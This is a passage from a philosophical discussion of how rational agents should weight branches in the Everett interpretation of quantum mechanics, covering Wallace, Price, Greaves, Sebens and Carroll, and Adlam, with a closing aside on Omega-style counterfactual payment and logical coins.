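The same reasoning extends to any number of branches with equal amplitudes. For unequal amplitudes, take the atom with Born weights of 2/3 for up and 1/3 for down. The experimenter links it to a second system with three possible readings, so that up goes with reading 1 or 2 and down goes with reading 3. Each reading has a Born weight of 1/3, so the three count equally, and up gets 2/3 because it has two of them. By measurement neutrality, up must also get 2/3 when the experimenter measures the atom without the second system. Further steps cover weights that aren't simple fractions.

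An egalitarian can accept everything except that use of measurement neutrality. On the egalitarian's picture, the linked measurement creates two up branches and one down branch, so up gets a weight of 2/3. The direct measurement creates one of each, so up gets 1/2. An egalitarian offered a deal that gains $10 on up and loses $15 on down would therefore accept it if the measurement is linked and refuse it if it is direct. The difference matters to the egalitarian because, on this picture, the two measurements produce different numbers of people.

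Wallace defends indifference to extra branching on practical grounds. To care about the number of branches, an agent would have to keep track of countless microscopic events that otherwise make no difference to her. He compares her to a man who says he wants to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. Nothing the man does could bring him closer to that goal, so it is doubtful whether he really has it. Saunders similarly argues that nobody ought to care about branching itself, since nobody can act on such a concern. These arguments give a good reason not to adopt egalitarianism as a policy, but a weaker reason to think that the number of successors doesn't matter.

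In *Probability in the Everett World*, Price challenges the first step of the argument with a character called Heretic. She agrees that up and down have equal amplitudes in a spin measurement, but weights up at 1/3 and down at 2/3, as if the state had been different. She therefore prefers betting on down to betting on up, even after learning that a machine will erase the result. In Price's view, calling her irrational assumes that the weights of the actual state should guide choice, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

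However, Heretic's preference would cost her money. With $1,000 at stake, she values the bet on up at $333 and the bet on down at $667, so she would pay $300 to switch from up to down. After the erasure, the universe is in the same state as if she hadn't switched, except that all her successors are $300 poorer. In a single world, a person who thinks a coin is biased can sensibly pay to switch bets, because only one side will come up. On Everett's view both results occur, so Heretic has to care about how a successor got the money even when no trace of this remains. She can do so consistently, but it is hard to see what she gains by paying the $300.

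Greaves accepts measurement neutrality but doesn't think an argument can start from it. If a measurement is an ordinary physical process, it isn't obvious why two processes should matter equally just because they measure the same thing. She relies more on the lack of alternatives to the Born weights. Suppose an agent squares the Born weights and rescales them to add up to 1. Two branches of weight 1/2 still count equally. But if one is divided into two pieces of weight 1/4, the squares are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/16, so the undivided branch gets 2/3. The rule depends on how finely one divides the state, as counting branches does.

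Greaves thinks an Everettian can accept the Born rule as basic if no argument compels them to accept it. David Papineau had noted that people have no agreed justification for guiding their choices by ordinary chances either, so demanding one for the Born rule would be a double standard.

### Caring about the whole set of branches

In *Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008) argues that the comparison with ordinary chances is unfair. In a single world, people who don't know what will happen can use probability as a guide without further justification. Greaves's agent does know what will happen, and her problem is how to distribute benefits and harms among many real people. Rationality alone doesn't require her to do that by maximising a weighted sum.

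In his main example, a shark has bitten off a swimmer's right leg, and surgeons offer to replace it with a copy of his left one. The swimmer might reasonably accept the operation's small risk of leaving him with no legs. Then he learns that the surgeons will actually copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up without legs. He is now much less willing, and hearing that the copy will be on a branch with very low weight doesn't reassure him. In the single-world case, he could disregard the legless version of himself because he was confident that no such person would exist, but on Everett's view that person certainly exists.

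Price suggests that an agent might refuse to let any successor fall below some minimum for the sake of modest gains to others. She might also buy lottery tickets because small losses for most of her successors would guarantee that one became rich. Some of these preferences conflict with dominance. Price compares leaving $1,000 to each of seven children with leaving $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. No child is worse off under the second will, but many people would consider it unjust. Adam Elga has suggested a similar case in which someone would rather be a physicist on some branches and a musician on others than a physicist on all of them, despite slightly preferring physics.

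The argument connecting undominated choices to weights assumed that each world's outcome has a value of its own. That assumption fails for an agent who cares about fairness or variety across branches. She resembles the agents with "nosy" preferences, except that the other worlds she cares about exist.

Wallace replies to Elga that ordinary choices can also seem to violate dominance. Someone with one square of chocolate might toss a coin to decide which of two friends gets it, even though he slightly prefers one of them. He hasn't violated dominance if "Alice gets it by a fair toss" and "Alice gets it because I favoured her" are different outcomes. This saves the axioms, but if an outcome's description can include what happens on other branches, the Born rule no longer gives the agent much guidance on how to treat her successors.

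Greaves replies to Price that sharing among children involves different people, whereas everyone who benefits from an Everettian choice is the agent herself. Price answers that decision theory is about what the agent cares about now, regardless of who experiences the outcome. For example, people on their deathbeds still make rational choices about a future they won't see. Greaves also suggests that there is "less of" a successor on a low-weight branch, although that successor is no less real. Price doesn't see why there being "less of" someone should make their pain matter less.

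Price makes a strong case that rationality doesn't require Born weights, but his alternatives are harder to live by. One is a rule against letting any successor fall below a minimum. Almost any act, including staying in bed, leads to disaster on some branch of tiny weight, so the rule would forbid almost everything. To use it, the agent has to ignore branches below some weight, and then she needs a reason why weight matters. Price also describes "outcome egalitarianism", which gives every result the same kind of claim without counting branches or assigning numbers. This avoids the problem that the number of branches is undefined, but the woman with the form can't use it to decide whether to sign. Price concedes that his suggestions fall well short of a complete policy, and he takes seriously the possibility that no policy is rationally preferred.

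### Not knowing which branch one is on

Sebens and Carroll avoid some of these difficulties by starting their argument after the measurement. Decoherence in an ordinary instrument takes less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whereas a thought takes tens of milliseconds, so for a short time there are two copies of Alice and neither knows the result. Even if each copy knows the entire quantum state, she can wonder which branch she is on.

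This assumes that Alice splits as soon as anything does, even before the result has affected her. Sebens and Carroll acknowledge that one could instead say there is a single Alice until it does. They prefer their view because the alternative depends on how one divides the universe into parts, but their view implies that events in the Andromeda galaxy constantly split people on Earth.

Sebens and Carroll's main premise is the Epistemic Separability Principle. Roughly, the probability Alice gives to a result on a display should depend only on the state of Alice and that display, not on what happens elsewhere. Suppose up and down have equal amplitudes, and a second display shows a heart with up and a diamond with down. Rewiring the second display to swap the symbols doesn't affect the first display, so the probability of down stays the same. Because the amplitudes are equal, the second display's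 state, considered without the first, is also unchanged, so the probability of a heart stays the same. But the heart appears with up before the rewiring and with down after it, so up and down must have equal probability. With unequal amplitudes, the rewiring would change the heart's weight, and the argument would fail.

For Born weights of 2/3 and 1/3, they use three displays and three branches of weight 1/3.

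| Branch | First wiring | Second wiring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | up, diamond, club | up, heart, club |
| 2 | up, heart, spade | up, heart, club |
| 3 | down, heart, club | down, diamond, spade |

Under both wirings, each display taken alone shows one symbol on two branches and another on the third. The principle therefore implies that down has the same probability under both wirings, as do diamond and spade. Under the second wiring, all three occur on the same branch, so their probabilities are equal. They must then also be equal under the first wiring, where the three occur on different branches, so each branch has a probability of 1/3. Up occurs on two of these branches, so its probability is 2/3. The principle also implies that the extra displays don't affect the probability of up, so it is 2/3 without them too.

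An egalitarian will object that Bob's measurement creates another copy of Alice, and that the number of copies matters. Sebens and Carroll accept this for ordinary duplicates. If someone goes to Neptune and builds a replica of a person's room with a copy of that person inside, then the original might, for all she knows, be on Neptune. In the quantum case, they reply, every copy is still within the system of Alice and her display, so she can give them all some probability without changing the probability of up. They think their principle is well supported but not beyond doubt, and call the derivation provisional.

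Their approach gives equal weight to copies on the same branch, but not always to copies on different branches. In a quantum version of Sleeping Beauty, a spin measurement with equal amplitudes replaces the coin, and Beauty wakes twice on the up branch and once on the down branch. Under a stronger version of the principle, the three wakings get 1/3 each, so up gets 2/3. If a second measurement instead splits the up branch, with one waking on each part, the wakings get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so up gets only 1/2.

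Emily Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) considers credences about where one is in a world whose overall description one takes as given. She argues that no way of assigning them is rationally compelling, and that in practice they express what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent who wants as many of her copies as possible to be right has a reason to count copies, but she could have a different aim. On this view, the separability principle is at most one reasonable policy. This agrees with Armstrong's finding that the odds Sleeping Beauty accepts depend on how she values her copies, and it again makes the weights depend on what the agent cares about.

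Even if Sebens and Carroll are right, the woman with the form has to choose before the measurement, when there is only one of her. Their account can still apply to her choice if we add the principle that she should choose now what she would rationally choose afterward, provided she learns nothing relevant in between. Greaves accepts this step but thinks it misses the real reason the woman signs, which is that she cares more about one successor than the other. On Greaves's view, the successors' later uncertainty about which branch they are in has little to do with her choice.

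### Worlds without Born weights

In his unpublished paper, Wallace also considers a universe that branches but attaches no numbers to its branches. The erasure argument then gives two branches 1/2 each and three branches 1/3 each. Splitting one of two branches would therefore lower the other's weight from 1/2 to 1/3, but if an agent is indifferent to extra branching, that weight should stay at 1/2. Both requirements seem reasonable, but no weights satisfy both. Born weights remove the conflict because three branches with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 are physically different, so the erasure argument no longer gives them equal weight. Wallace concludes that agents can derive a rule for probabilities only in a universe whose branching resembles that of quantum mechanics.

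The requirement that weights stay the same when a world is divided more finely also applies outside physics, and equal weights violated it in the digit problem. But many sets of weights satisfy it, including very uneven ones. The Deutsch–Wallace argument narrows them down by comparing physical states in which two results are swapped.

If Omega used a spin measurement with equal amplitudes as its coin, the heads world would be a branch with a Born weight of 1/2. An agent that had seen tails could no longer refuse to pay on the grounds that the heads world doesn't exist. It could still refuse because it has no future selves on the heads branch, and Greaves's caring measure covers only an agent's successors. To pay, it would have to care about all the successors of the agent it was before the measurement.

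A mathematical coin provides even less. 2^65536 starts with an even digit in every branch, so the ODD world has no amplitude to square. Nor can anyone prepare a state in which even and odd are swapped. An agent can still get a weight from Benford's law, but only if it decides to treat this number like other powers of 2.
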